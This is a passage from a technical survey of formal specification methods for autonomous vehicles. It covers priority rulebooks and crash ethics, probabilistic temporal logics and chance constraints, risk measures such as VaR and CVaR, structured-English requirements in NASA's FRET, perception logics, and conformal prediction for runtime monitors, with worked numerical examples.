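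The collision score was the car's expected forward speed at impact under full braking. In the first version, a single rule covered all collisions. The planner chose to swerve into the vehicle in the opposite lane because the longer path left more room to brake. In the second version, the researchers split the rule in two and gave avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault priority over avoiding those caused by someone else. The planner then kept the car in its lane, where it would hit the vehicle driving the wrong way.

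If the swerve adds 1 metre of braking distance, the scores are roughly as follows, in metres per second:

| Trajectory | Single collision rule | At-fault collisions | Collisions caused by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 4.1 | 0 | 4.1 |
| Swerve | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0 |

Splitting the rule reversed a strict preference. This is consistent with the refinement theorem, because splitting a rule undoes a merger and is not one of the three permitted operations. An author who might later want to distinguish between kinds of collision should therefore give each kind its own rule from the start.

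An ethical objection to the second rulebook is that it ranks avoiding blame above reducing harm. Because the ranking is strict, the car would hit a wrong-way vehicle at 15 m/s to avoid an at-fault collision at 1 m/s. The wrong-way vehicle may carry passengers who did nothing wrong, and the car's own passengers would suffer the harder impact too. The ranking would also benefit a manufacturer that has to pay for the crashes its cars cause.

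But minimising harm regardless of who suffers it is also open to objection, because the swerve spares the driver who caused the danger and hits one who was driving correctly. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* argues that crash algorithms must go beyond harm minimisation and distinguish between people involved in a dangerous situation and people who are not. That supports treating the two vehicles differently, though involvement and legal fault are not always the same. A child who runs into the road may have legally caused the collision, but few people would want a car to hit her to avoid denting a parked van.

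A rulebook can express several positions between these two. If harm ranks first and fault second, fault matters only when harms tie, which will hardly ever happen. Impacts at 3.4 and 4.1 m/s are not a tie, so the car swerves again. If the author groups impact speeds into intervals, 3.4 and 4.1 m/s might count as equally bad, in which case fault decides, but a much harder impact would still outweigh fault. For the child and the van, the author could place harm to people above both collision rules. The formalism gives no reason to prefer one of these rulebooks. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, had already concluded that some decisions before a crash have a moral component and that there is no obvious way to encode complex human morals in software. Rulebooks make the encoding easier to write and inspect, but someone still has to decide which morals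 to encode.

Censi and colleagues hold that national and global regulations, rather than engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after an informed public debate. They consider every priority below human safety open to discussion. Such a debate may not produce one fixed order. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) reports interviews in which experts consistently treated safety as non-negotiable but often weighted legality according to the situation. The study presents this as a difficulty for fixed hierarchies. One answer, as in the earlier work on traffic rule exceptions, is to give each type of situation its own ranking. For instance, Chang and colleagues suggest that an ambulance on duty might rank progress above rules about the road's structure, such as not driving against the flow of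 traffic.

### How many rules a car needs

As of 2019, nuTonomy's production rulebooks had about 15 rules, enough for driverless operation in a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as "do not scare farm animals". They expected to organise these into about a dozen ranked groups. Going from 15 rules to 200 raises the number of pairs from 105 to 19,900, too many to consider separately. Ranking a dozen groups is manageable, and the rulebook's author can leave rules within a group unranked.

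These figures are the developers' own, and 200 is a forecast. The number of rules a car can use also depends on its hardware, since a rule about farm animals is useless to a car that can't detect them. In a talk at the June 2026 IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium workshop, Censi described a trade-off between the number and complexity of the rules, the cost of the sensors, actuators and computing needed to follow them, and the car's performance. According to the workshop's organisers, developing rulebooks that connect what regulators intend with what software does was still an open problem.

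## Stating probability and risk in a specification

A rulebook compares trajectories by their violation scores, but a planner has to choose a trajectory before those scores are certain. Whether a car passes a parked van safely, for example, may depend on whether somebody opens the van's door. When the planner chooses, the score is therefore a random variable, a number with several possible values that each have a probability. A specification can limit the probability of a violation, or it can limit a measure of how bad the violation could be.

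A chance constraint sets a limit on a probability, as in "the car hits nobody with probability at least 0.999". Specification languages differ in where they put the probability within a formula, and moving it can change the meaning drastically.

### Probabilistic computation tree logic

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) describes systems that move in steps between a finite number of states. In the simplest model, a Markov chain, the probability of each move depends only on the current state. Suppose a drone's camera looks for a person on a landing pad, and each frame detects her with probability 0.8 if no earlier frame has. The probability of detection within two frames is $1 - 0.2^2 = 0.96$, so the drone satisfies

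$$P_{\geq 0.96}[F^{\leq 2}\,\textit{detected}].$$

It would need a third frame to reach 0.99.

Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, describe a larger version, PCTL*, which has two kinds of formula:

- A **state formula** is true or false in a single state. It can be a basic fact such as "detected", a combination of state formulas with "and" or "not", or a probability requirement $P_{\sim p}[\Psi]$, where $\Psi$ is a path formula and $\sim$ is one of $<$, $\leq$, $>$ and $\geq$.
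- A **path formula** is true or false of one complete run. It can be a state formula, which must then hold at the start of the run, or it can be built from other path formulas with "and", "not", $X$ ("at the next step"), $U$ ("until") or $U^{\leq n}$ ("until", with a deadline of $n$ steps).

The operator $P$ adds up the probabilities of all runs from the current state that satisfy $\Psi$ and compares the total with $p$.

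In PCTL, every temporal operator needs its own $P$ directly around it. PCTL* lifts this restriction, so an engineer can write $P_{\geq 0.9}[G\,F\,\textit{charged}]$, which means that with probability at least 0.9 the robot keeps returning to its charger forever.

Programs such as PRISM and Storm check these formulas automatically. An engineer must give them a probability for every possible move, but the probabilities need not follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution. A car's position and speed vary continuously, so the engineer must either divide them into cells or use a language designed for continuous quantities.

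### Chance constraints inside STL

Sadigh and Kapoor (2015), in *Safe Control under Uncertainty*, extend STL by attaching a probability to each basic inequality. Their language is called probabilistic signal temporal logic (PrSTL). A basic formula holds at time $t$ if

$$P(\lambda_{\alpha_t}(x(t)) < 0) > 1 - \epsilon_t,$$

where $x(t)$ is the state of the system, $\alpha_t$ is a random quantity such as the position of a wall, and $\epsilon_t$ is the permitted probability of failure. "And", "always", "eventually" and "until" then combine these formulas as in ordinary STL. If $\alpha_t$ has only one possible value, PrSTL reduces to STL.

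The definition allows any distribution, but calculating the probability is difficult for most of them. Sadigh and Kapoor's planner therefore requires $\alpha_t$ to follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and $\lambda$ to have the form $\alpha_t^{\top}x$. The chance constraint then becomes an ordinary inequality,

$$\mu^{\top}x - \Phi^{-1}(\epsilon)\,\lVert\Sigma^{1/2}x\rVert < 0,$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of $\alpha_t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For $\epsilon$ below 0.5, $\Phi^{-1}(\epsilon)$ is negative, so the second term adds a safety margin that grows with the uncertainty. Suppose a car estimates that a wall is 20 metres ahead, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, it must stay 0.49 metres short of the estimated position. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the margin is 0.93 metres.

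The probability in such a formula is the system's own estimate, so it is useful only if it matches the actual frequency. Sadigh and Kapoor simulated a quadrotor that had to stay below a ceiling with probability 0.95 while learning the ceiling's position from its sensors. Its first estimate of the ceiling was too high. If it had relied on that estimate, it could have satisfied the formula and still crashed. It avoided this by updating the estimate and replanning at every step.

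In *Safe Autonomy Under Perception Uncertainty Using Chance-Constrained Temporal Logic*, Jha, Raman and colleagues define a closely related language, C2TL. Its basic formulas have the form $\Pr(\varphi) \geq 1 - \delta$, where $\varphi$ can combine several linear inequalities with random Gaussian coefficients. The temporal operators again stay outside the probability. Jha and colleagues argue that perception concerns a single instant, while the timing in a mission, such as visiting two places in order, is usually not uncertain. They acknowledge that errors in predicting what other vehicles will do also affect how the situation develops.

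Combining inequalities inside one probability matters for obstacles. A car is clear of a box-shaped obstacle if it is beyond at least one of the box's sides. C2TL can therefore require clearance from all obstacles at one instant with

$$\Pr\Big(\bigwedge_j \bigvee_i a_{ij}x + b_{ij} \leq 0\Big) \geq 1 - \delta,$$

where $j$ numbers the obstacles and $i$ the sides of each. PrSTL has to attach a probability to each side separately. Suppose a traffic cone stands at either the left or the right edge of a lane, with equal probability, and the car drives down the middle. The car is certain to miss the cone, but the probability of passing it on any particular side is only 0.5.

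The same example shows a weakness of the Gaussian assumption. A bell curve fitted to the cone's two possible positions peaks in the middle of the lane, where the cone never stands.

Negation also needs care in both languages. Suppose the probability that the road is clear is 0.5, and a rule requires the car to brake if the road is "not clear with probability at least 0.95". If "not" applies to the whole chance constraint, the car brakes, because 0.5 is less than 0.95. If it applies only to "clear", the car drives on, because the probability that the road is not clear is only 0.5. C2TL has a separate symbol for each meaning, while PrSTL has only the second.

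Other languages also place the uncertainty in the basic formulas. *Perception-Based Temporal Logic Planning in Uncertain Semantic Maps* (2020) does this for teams of robots whose maps have uncertain positions and labels. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes Gaussian Distribution Temporal Logic, which can express requirements on the probability distribution itself, such as that a robot's uncertainty about its own position stay small.

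### The position of the probability

Compare two requirements for a car that takes 50 steps:

$$G_{[1,50]}\big(P(\textit{clear}) \geq 0.99\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P\big(G_{[1,50]}\,\textit{clear}\big) \geq 0.99.$$

The left-hand formula, the kind PrSTL and C2TL use, requires the car to be clear with probability 0.99 at each step. The right-hand formula requires it to be clear at all 50 steps with probability 0.99. If the steps are independent, a car that just meets the left-hand requirement stays clear throughout with probability $0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$, so it fails in about four runs out of ten.

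The overall probability depends on how failures at different steps are related:

| Relation between failures | Probability of staying clear throughout |
|---|---|
| All occur in the same runs | 0.99 |
| Independent | 0.605 |
| Never two in the same run | 0.50 |

A misplaced wall on the map can make many steps fail together, which brings the overall probability closer to 0.99, while pedestrians who walk out independently of one another bring it closer to 0.605. The left-hand formula also depends on step length. If the engineer halves the step length and the failures are still independent, the overall probability falls to $0.99^{100} \approx 0.366$.

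PCTL* offers a third version, $P_{\geq 1}[G(P_{\geq 0.99}[X\,\textit{clear}])]$. It requires that from every state the car can reach, the next step is clear with probability at least 0.99. The probability of 50 clear steps in a row is then at least $0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$, because the 0.99 bound holds at each step whatever state the car has reached.

For "eventually", by contrast, putting the probability inside makes the requirement stricter. Suppose a car waits to merge, and a gap in traffic will appear at exactly one of the next ten moments, each equally likely. A gap is certain to appear eventually, so $P(F\,\textit{gap}) = 1$. But the requirement $F(P(\textit{gap}) \geq 0.9)$ fails, because the probability of a gap at any given moment is at most 0.1.

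*Control with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) presents a different language that is also called PrSTL. It has an explicit probability operator, which applies to a separate class of formulas called event formulas.

### The union bound

An engineer who wants an overall guarantee but does not know how failures are related can use the union bound, also called Boole's inequality. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never greater than the sum of their probabilities:

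$$P(A_1 \text{ or } \cdots \text{ or } A_N) \leq P(A_1) + \cdots + P(A_N).$$

To keep the total risk over 50 steps below 0.01, a planner can allow each step a risk of $0.01/50 = 0.0002$, because the total risk is at most the sum of the risks at each step. Jha and colleagues also use this bound to divide the risk at one instant among several obstacles.

The sum is exact if no two failures can occur in the same run. Jha and colleagues state that it is exact for independent constraints, but it is then slightly too high, though the error is tiny at low risks. With 50 independent risks of 0.0002, the sum is 0.01 and the true total is 0.00995. If all the failures coincide, the true total is only 0.0002, so the planner overestimates the risk by a factor of 50 and is more cautious than it needs to be.

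That caution requires wider margins. With a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, limiting the risk to 0.01 requires a margin of 0.70 metres from a wall, while limiting it to 0.0002 requires 1.06 metres. On a narrow street, the extra 36 centimetres may leave the planner with no permitted route.

Jha and colleagues measured the effect in simulation. A vehicle that crossed an uncertain map with a permitted risk of 0.01 broke the specification in 8 of 10,000 runs, a rate of 0.0008. In a second test, where a car overtook a trailer that might change lanes, the permitted risk was 0.015 and the observed violation rate was 0.0004. The violation rates were therefore about 12 and 37 times lower than permitted. The union bound and the planner's equal division of risk among the constraints could both have contributed to this gap.

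An equal division wastes risk on constraints that do not need it, such as those for moments when the car is far from any obstacle. Jha and colleagues' planner can redistribute it:

1. It solves the problem with equal shares.
2. It finds the constraints that the plan meets with room to spare and reduces their shares.
3. It divides the saved risk among the constraints that actually restrict the plan.
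4. It solves the problem again and repeats the process until the cost improves by less than 1%.

If only one of the 50 steps passes close to the wall, that step might receive a risk allowance of 0.009 from the total. The required margin would then shrink from 1.06 to 0.71 metres, with the same overall guarantee.

### Four measures of risk

Chance constraints treat all violations alike. A risk measure instead turns the whole distribution of a violation score into one number. Wongpiromsarn lists four common ones for a random score $f$:

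- The **expected value**, $E[f]$, is the average score weighted by probability.
- The **worst case** is the highest score that can occur.
- **Value at risk** (VaR) at level $\alpha$ is the lowest score $d$ for which $P(f \leq d) \geq \alpha$.
- **Conditional value at risk** (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the average over the worst $1-\alpha$ share of outcomes. Its general formula is $\inf_{\beta}\{\beta + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}E[\max(f-\beta, 0)]\}$.

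Suppose a robot must deliver 100 glass bottles unbroken, and its violation score is the number it breaks. On the main road it breaks none with probability 0.94, 10 with probability 0.05 and all 100 with probability 0.01. The expected value is $0.05 \cdot 10 + 0.01 \cdot 100 = 1.5$, and the worst case is 100. At level 0.95, VaR is 10, because the probability of breaking none is only 0.94. The worst 5% of outcomes consist of the 1% in which all the bottles break and another 4% in which 10 break, so CVaR is $(0.01 \cdot 100 + 0.04 \cdot 10)/0.05 = 28$.

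The robot could also take a flight of steps, where it usually breaks nothing but has a 0.04 probability of falling, or a cobbled lane, where it always breaks 12 bottles.

| Route | Expected value | VaR at 0.95 | CVaR at 0.95 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 1.5 | 10 | 28 | 100 |
| Steps | 4 | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| Cobbled lane | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The main road is best by expected value, the steps by VaR, and the cobbled lane by both CVaR and the worst case. VaR at level 0.95 is unaffected by the fall because the fall's probability is below 5%. Raising the level to 0.97 increases the VaR of the steps from 0 to 100, so a small change in the level can reverse the choice.

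VaR can also hide a risk that appears when several machines do the same thing. Suppose two robots take the steps independently. Each has a VaR of 0, but the probability that neither falls is only $0.96^2 = 0.9216$, so the VaR of their combined losses is 100. CVaR avoids this problem because the CVaR of a total loss is never more than the sum of the individual CVaRs.

Any risk measure used for planning should be monotone, meaning that if one trajectory scores no worse than another in every possible outcome, its risk is no higher. All four measures are monotone, but variance is not, because a robot that always breaks all 100 bottles has zero variance, while one that sometimes breaks fewer has a higher variance.

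### The risk of low robustness

Suppose two cars each break a clearance rule in 1% of runs. In the other 99%, one keeps half a metre more than the required distance and the other only a centimetre more. They have the same failure probability, but the second car has almost no protection if its sensors or brakes work slightly worse than expected.

Lindemann, Matni and Pappas (2021), in *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes*, measure this difference by applying a risk measure to STL robustness. Since high robustness is good and risk measures treat high numbers as bad, they reverse the sign and calculate

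$$R(-\rho(\varphi, t)),$$

where $\rho$ is the robustness of formula $\varphi$ on a random trajectory and $R$ is the risk measure. If the result for VaR at level 0.95 is −0.3, the trajectory meets the requirement with a margin of at least 0.3 in at least 95% of cases.

Applying a risk measure to standard robustness is an approximation. The exact definition uses the distance from a trajectory to the nearest one that breaks the formula, which is hard to calculate. Standard robustness never exceeds that distance, so with any monotone risk measure the approximation never underestimates the risk. It is also better for measuring violations, because the exact distance is zero for every trajectory that breaks the formula, however badly.

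*Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) compares six paths for a delivery robot that must visit two places in order and avoid two areas. When the areas' positions were known, four of the paths had the same robustness margin, 0.25. With random positions, three of those four still had almost identical margins at risk level 0.9. At level 0.975, one kept a margin of about 0.25, while the other two fell to about 0.08. A requirement to succeed with probability 0.975 would accept all three paths without showing this difference.

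The method needs only recorded or simulated runs, not a formula for the distribution. For $N$ independent runs, the upper estimate of VaR is the lowest value $d$ for which the share of runs at or below $d$ is at least

$$\alpha + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

For a continuous distribution, the true VaR is no higher than this estimate with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 15,000 runs and $\delta = 0.01$, the correction is about 0.013, so the estimate for level 0.95 is the 96.3rd percentile of the data. Rarer events need far more data, about 2.6 million runs at level 0.999, because the correction there must be no larger than 0.001.

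In a driving simulator, Lindemann and colleagues tested four neural networks that steered a car through two left turns. The car had to stay within 2.25 metres of its path, and each network drove 1,000 times with random starting positions and steering noise. Of the two best networks, one had learned to imitate an expert program's steering, and the other had learned a safety function from the program's driving. The table shows the estimates; lower values are better.

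| Network | Expected value | VaR at 0.95 | Runs within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | −0.248 | 0.462 | 97.5% |
| Safety function | −0.375 | 1.125 | 86.3% |

The safety-function network scores better than the imitation network on expected value because it usually stayed closer to the path, but worse on VaR because it went far off the path more often. The average understates the worst runs because the researchers counted any violation larger than 1.25 metres as 1.25 metres. The large errors occurred early in the drive. After the first ten seconds, the safety-function network stayed within the limit in every run, with a margin of at least 0.79 metres in 95% of them.

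This comparison is stronger evidence against relying on averages than against relying on failure probabilities, because the share of successful runs ranks the two networks in the same order as VaR. The delivery robot example shows more clearly that robustness risk adds information.

### Probabilistic requirements in structured English

Few engineers write temporal logic fluently, and probabilities make mistakes easier. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets them write in FRETISH, a restricted form of English that the tool translates into logic. Mavridou and colleagues added probabilities to it. With simplified names, one of their requirements for an aircraft's runway monitor reads:

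*whenever incursion Detector shall with probability > 0.9999 within 10 ticks satisfy detected*

An incursion is an obstruction on the runway, and a tick is one time step. FRETISH already had fields for the mode in which a requirement applies, the triggering condition, the component, the timing and the response. The probability field and the condition "whenever" are new. The older condition "upon" applies only when the incursion begins, while "whenever" starts a new ten-tick deadline at every tick while the incursion lasts.

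Mavridou and colleagues considered three positions for the probability field. If the field came directly before the response, the probability would apply to a fact about a single state, which is either true or false. If it came at the start of the sentence, the probability would also cover the condition, so a detector could pass because incursions are rare. For example, if incursions occur on 0.5% of take-offs and the detector never works, the statement "if there is an incursion, the detector reports it" is still true on 99.5% of take-offs. The researchers therefore put the field before the timing, where the probability applies only once the condition holds.

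FRET builds the PCTL* formula from the inside out. "Within 10 ticks" becomes $F^{\leq 10}\,\textit{detected}$, the probability goes around it, and "whenever" adds an "always" and an implication:

$$P_{\geq 1}\big[G(\textit{incursion} \rightarrow P_{>0.9999}[F^{\leq 10}\,\textit{detected}])\big]$$

The outer $P_{\geq 1}$ means that this must hold with probability 1. The 0.9999 applies to each deadline, not to the detector's lifetime. If a detector has a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing each incursion, and the misses are independent, the probability of at least one miss over 10,000 incursions is about 63%.

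The extension raises the number of possible field combinations from 160 to 560. To check the translations, the researchers generated over 7,000 random Markov chains and compared PRISM's result for each formula with that of a separate program that interprets the fields directly. The comparison exposed a subtle error in which a requirement for a particular mode had no effect if the mode never ended.

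They then tried to express 391 existing requirements:

| Source | Requirements | Expressed in FRETISH |
|---|---|---|
| A 2008 survey of industrial requirements | 133 | 108 |
| Papers citing that survey | 199 | 175 |
| A public benchmark collection | 38 | 30 |
| An aircraft perception system | 21 | 21 |
| Total | 391 | 334 |

Most of the 57 failures involved an "until" with a deadline or a time window that does not start at zero, such as "between 0.5 and 2 time units". The 85% success rate applies only to requirements that PCTL* can express. The researchers excluded requirements about long-run averages and accumulated costs, so the extension can express a limit on how often something goes wrong but not on the expected size of the damage.

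A research centre of the aerospace company RTX supplied the aircraft requirements. It reported that FRETISH makes the logic accessible to typical engineers, though conditions and modes take some learning. One of the paper's authors works there, so its assessment is not independent. Checking that the 21 formulas had the intended meaning took about 30 hours of discussion. Even so, in the published English version of one requirement, a probability must be greater than "0.99%", while the FRETISH version has 0.9999. Structured English makes such a discrepancy easier to notice, but a person still has to decide which number is right.

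### Several requirements in one formula

Wongpiromsarn observes that these probabilistic and risk-based logics combine all requirements into a single formula and so cannot express that some matter more than others. Suppose a car must avoid pedestrians and stay in its lane:

$$P_{\geq 0.99}[G(\textit{clear} \wedge \textit{in lane})]$$

One plan never hits anyone but leaves the lane in 2% of runs. Another never leaves the lane but hits a pedestrian in 2% of runs. Both satisfy the joint requirement with probability 0.98, so both fail the formula. If both rates were 0.5%, both plans would satisfy it.

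Separate thresholds help in this example. If the specification requires a probability of 0.999 for avoiding pedestrians and 0.95 for staying in the lane, only the first plan passes. But a stricter threshold is not the same as a higher priority. Suppose an obstruction leaves the car with only two plans:

| Plan | Avoids pedestrians (0.999 required) | Stays in lane (0.95 required) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
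| Move over | 0.9995 | 0.90 | Fail |
| Keep to the lane | 0.99 | 1.00 | Fail |

Most people would want the car to move over, because staying in its lane makes hitting a pedestrian 20 times as likely. The specification rejects both plans without ranking them.

Robustness risk grades violations, but it is based on a single robustness number that already mixes the requirements and their units. Lindemann and colleagues let engineers convert robustness into a monetary cost, but the conversion applies to the combined number, so it cannot assign a higher cost to hitting a pedestrian than to leaving the lane. Wongpiromsarn instead keeps the rules separate and gives each its own risk measure, so they can still be ranked.

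## Uncertainty from learned perception and prediction

Violation scores and risk measures depend on physical quantities, such as the distance between a car and a pedestrian, which the car can only estimate. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a perception subsystem that combines readings from cameras, laser scanners (lidar) and other sensors, detects and tracks objects, and builds the representation of the surroundings that the planner uses. Much of this subsystem usually consists of components trained on data. These components can miss an object, detect one that is not there, misplace it or mislabel it.

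In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) reports that different sensors had detected her, but the software did not consistently classify her as one type of object, so the car could not predict her path.

### The world and the model's output

Suppose a rule requires a car to stay at least 2 metres from every pedestrian:

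$$G\,\big(\forall p:\; d(p) \geq 2\big)$$

If the rule is about the world, $p$ ranges over the people who are actually there and $d(p)$ is their true distance. A monitor on board the car can evaluate the formula only over the detector's list of pedestrians, with the distances the detector estimates. The two readings can give opposite verdicts:

| Actual situation | Detector's output | True margin | Monitor's margin | Monitor's verdict |
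|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at 0.5 m | Nothing | −1.5 m | Infinite | Compliance |
| Pedestrian at 1.5 m | Cyclist at 1.5 m | −0.5 m | Infinite | Compliance |
| Pedestrian at 1.8 m | Pedestrian at 2.3 m | −0.2 m | 0.3 m | Compliance |
| Nobody | Pedestrian at 1 m | Infinite | −1 m | Violation |

When the detector misses the pedestrian, its list of pedestrians is empty, so any requirement that applies to every pedestrian on the list is satisfied. Robustness is the minimum margin over the list, which is infinite by convention when the list is empty, so the most dangerous error in the table gets the best possible score.

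An engineer can relate the car's distance from detected pedestrians to its distance from actual ones by writing a separate specification for the perception output. If the detector never misses a pedestrian and never misplaces one by more than 0.5 metres, then a car that stays 2.5 metres from every detected pedestrian also stays at least 2 metres from every actual one. The planner's developers can prove that the car keeps the 2.5-metre distance without knowing how the detector works, but the 2-metre guarantee also depends on the claim about the detector.

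### Languages for perception data

STL is awkward for specifying a detector's output because it describes a fixed set of signals, while the number of objects changes from one camera frame to the next. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) adds that STL cannot compare objects in different frames. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), which Dokhanchi and colleagues introduced in 2018, can handle a changing number of objects and compare them across frames. It has variables that range over the objects in a frame, and functions that return an object's class and the detector's confidence in it. It can also store a frame's time or number so that later parts of the formula can refer to that frame.

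Hekmatnejad and colleagues extended TQTL into Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), which can also describe regions of space. An STPL formula can refer to the box a detector draws around an object, the box's area and its overlap with other boxes. For example, it can require every three-dimensional box to contain at least one lidar point.

One of Balakrishnan and colleagues' requirements concerns objects that should persist from frame to frame. With simplified notation, it is

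$$\forall id_1.\Big(\big(P(id_1) > 0.8 \wedge \textit{inside}(id_1)\big) \rightarrow \odot\,\exists id_2.\big(id_2 = id_1 \wedge P(id_2) > 0.7\big)\Big)$$

- $\forall id_1$ means "for every object in the current frame".
- $P(id_1) > 0.8$ restricts the check to objects that the detector reports with confidence above 0.8.
- $\textit{inside}(id_1)$ restricts it to objects away from the edges of the image, so that a car driving into view does not cause a false alarm.
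- $\odot$ moves to the previous frame.
- $\exists id_2.(id_2 = id_1 \wedge P(id_2) > 0.7)$ requires that frame to contain an object with the same identification number and a confidence above 0.7.

This formula refers to past frames, so it does not register a disappearance when it happens. If the detector loses a cyclist, she is absent from the current frame and there is nothing to check. The violation appears only when she is detected again with high confidence. Hekmatnejad and colleagues give a forward-looking requirement that every newly detected object must also appear in the next two frames if those frames fall within one second.

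They tested it on six frames from KITTI, a public driving dataset, using the output of a detector called SqueezeDet, and the requirement failed. Pedestrian 4 is in the first frame, but the next frame, 0.04 seconds later, contains only objects 1 to 3. Pedestrian 4's box spans pixels 861 to 954 horizontally, and pedestrian 3's box in the next frame spans pixels 877 to 972. The boxes overlap by about four-fifths, so they probably show the same person with a new number.

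A spatial requirement helps identify such errors. Balakrishnan and colleagues require each object's box to overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30%. Between the same two KITTI frames, the box of pedestrian 3 jumps about 350 pixels to the right and does not overlap its old position, which suggests a mix-up in the numbering.

These checks are fast enough to run while driving. In Balakrishnan and colleagues' 2021 tests, checking each frame took about 7 microseconds with two objects and half a millisecond with ten. The time grows exponentially with the number of object variables in the formula, so requirements that relate many objects at once are much slower to check.

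The checks also work without ground truth, a verified record of what was actually there, but they only test whether the output is consistent. A detector that misses a pedestrian in every frame violates none of these requirements, and Hekmatnejad and colleagues explicitly assume in their examples that the detector always detects objects. To test that assumption, an engineer has to add ground truth to the data and require, say, that every actual pedestrian within 30 metres appear in the output within three frames. Ground truth can also be wrong, and Hekmatnejad and colleagues found inconsistencies in KITTI's own labels when they ran their tool on them.

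### Intervals and three-valued verdicts

If the detector does find the pedestrian and its distance error has a known limit, a monitor can calculate with intervals instead of single numbers. Suppose the error is at most 0.5 metres and the car must again stay 2 metres away. Three readings of 3.1, 2.3 and 2.8 metres then give these margins:

| | Measured distance | Lowest possible margin | Highest possible margin |
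|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 1 | 3.1 m | 0.6 m | 1.6 m |
| Reading 2 | 2.3 m | −0.2 m | 0.8 m |
| Reading 3 | 2.8 m | 0.3 m | 1.3 m |
| "Always" | | −0.2 m | 0.8 m |
| "Eventually" | | 0.6 m | 1.6 m |

The usual minimums and maximums apply to each end of the interval separately. Negation flips the sign of each end and swaps the two. The verdict is "true" if the whole interval lies above zero, "false" if it lies below zero, and "unknown" otherwise. Here "eventually at least 2 metres away" is true, while "always at least 2 metres away" is unknown.

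Intervals can also represent uncertainty about the future. If a car must keep its distance for ten seconds and its lowest margin over the first four is 0.5 metres, the final robustness lies between minus infinity and 0.5. An "always" requirement can therefore be violated before the window ends, but its satisfaction can't be confirmed until then.

Calculating each part separately loses information about errors that the parts share. For the second reading, the monitor reports "the distance is at least 2 metres, or it is not" as unknown, although the statement is true at any distance. Both halves depend on the same measurement, but the calculation treats their errors as unrelated. This makes the monitor more cautious than necessary, but not wrong.

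Finding the limit on the error is a more serious difficulty. The manufacturer of a laser scanner may be able to state a limit, but a neural network that usually locates pedestrians to within 0.5 metres may occasionally miss a pedestrian entirely. An interval wide enough to cover every possible error would make almost every verdict unknown.

### Conformal prediction for one rule

Conformal prediction replaces the absolute limit with one that holds with a stated probability. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, applied it to monitors that forecast whether a system will satisfy an STL formula. A learned model predicts the rest of the trajectory from what the monitor has observed so far, and the formula's robustness on the predicted trajectory is the forecast. The method then works as follows:

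1. Collect $K$ trajectories that played no part in training the model. These are the calibration data.
2. For each one, calculate the error $R = \hat\rho - \rho$, where $\hat\rho$ is the predicted robustness and $\rho$ is the actual robustness. A positive error means that the prediction was too optimistic.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest. For a permitted failure probability $\delta$, take the error in position $p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this error $C$.
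4. While the system runs, subtract $C$ from each new prediction. The actual robustness is at least $\hat\rho - C$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

With 99 calibration errors and a target of 90%, the lower bound for the rule about staying 2 metres from pedestrians uses the 90th smallest error, since $100 \times 0.9 = 90$. If that error is 0.8 metres, a predicted robustness of 1.2 gives a lower bound of 0.4, and the monitor reports that the car will comply. A predicted robustness of 0.5 gives a lower bound of −0.3, so the monitor gives no verdict. A negative lower bound does not predict a violation, because the actual robustness may well be higher.

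The guarantee follows from how the errors rank. If the new trajectory comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve or the model is inaccurate. A poor model produces large errors, which lead to a large $C$ and few verdicts.

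Conformal prediction can also cover missed pedestrians if the calibration data include their true positions. Each miss then produces a very large error, because the model predicted a comfortable margin where there was none. However, the size of the nine largest errors has no effect on $C$, so the detector could miss a pedestrian in nine of the 99 recordings and $C$ would still be 0.8. If the target were 99%, $C$ would be the largest error, and a single miss could make it so large that the monitor would rarely reach a verdict.

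In 2022, Lindemann and colleagues ran tests on a simulated F-16 that had to stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds. With 5,680 calibration trajectories and a target of 95%, the bound held on 96 of 100 test flights. For each of two simulated cars, with 200 calibration trajectories, it held on 95 of 100 test drives. In one of the 200 test drives, the monitor predicted compliance and the car then broke the rule.

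### Several rules at once

A car with ten rules needs ten bounds that all hold at once. By the union bound, they do so with probability at least 90% if each holds with probability 99%. With 99 calibration errors sorted in increasing order, each bound is the error at position $100 \times 0.99 = 99$, which is the largest. With 98 errors, the formula gives $99 \times 0.99 = 98.01$, which rounds up to position 99. That position does not exist, so the method provides no finite bound.

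The same problem arises when the monitor requires a bound for every future moment. Lindemann and colleagues' alternative method bounds the predicted state at each time step and calculates the worst robustness within those bounds. This helps an engineer see which part of a formula might be violated, and when. But the F-16 requirement covered 200 steps, so each step was allowed a failure probability of only 0.00025. Even with 5,680 calibration trajectories, the bound for each step had to be the largest error in the calibration data.

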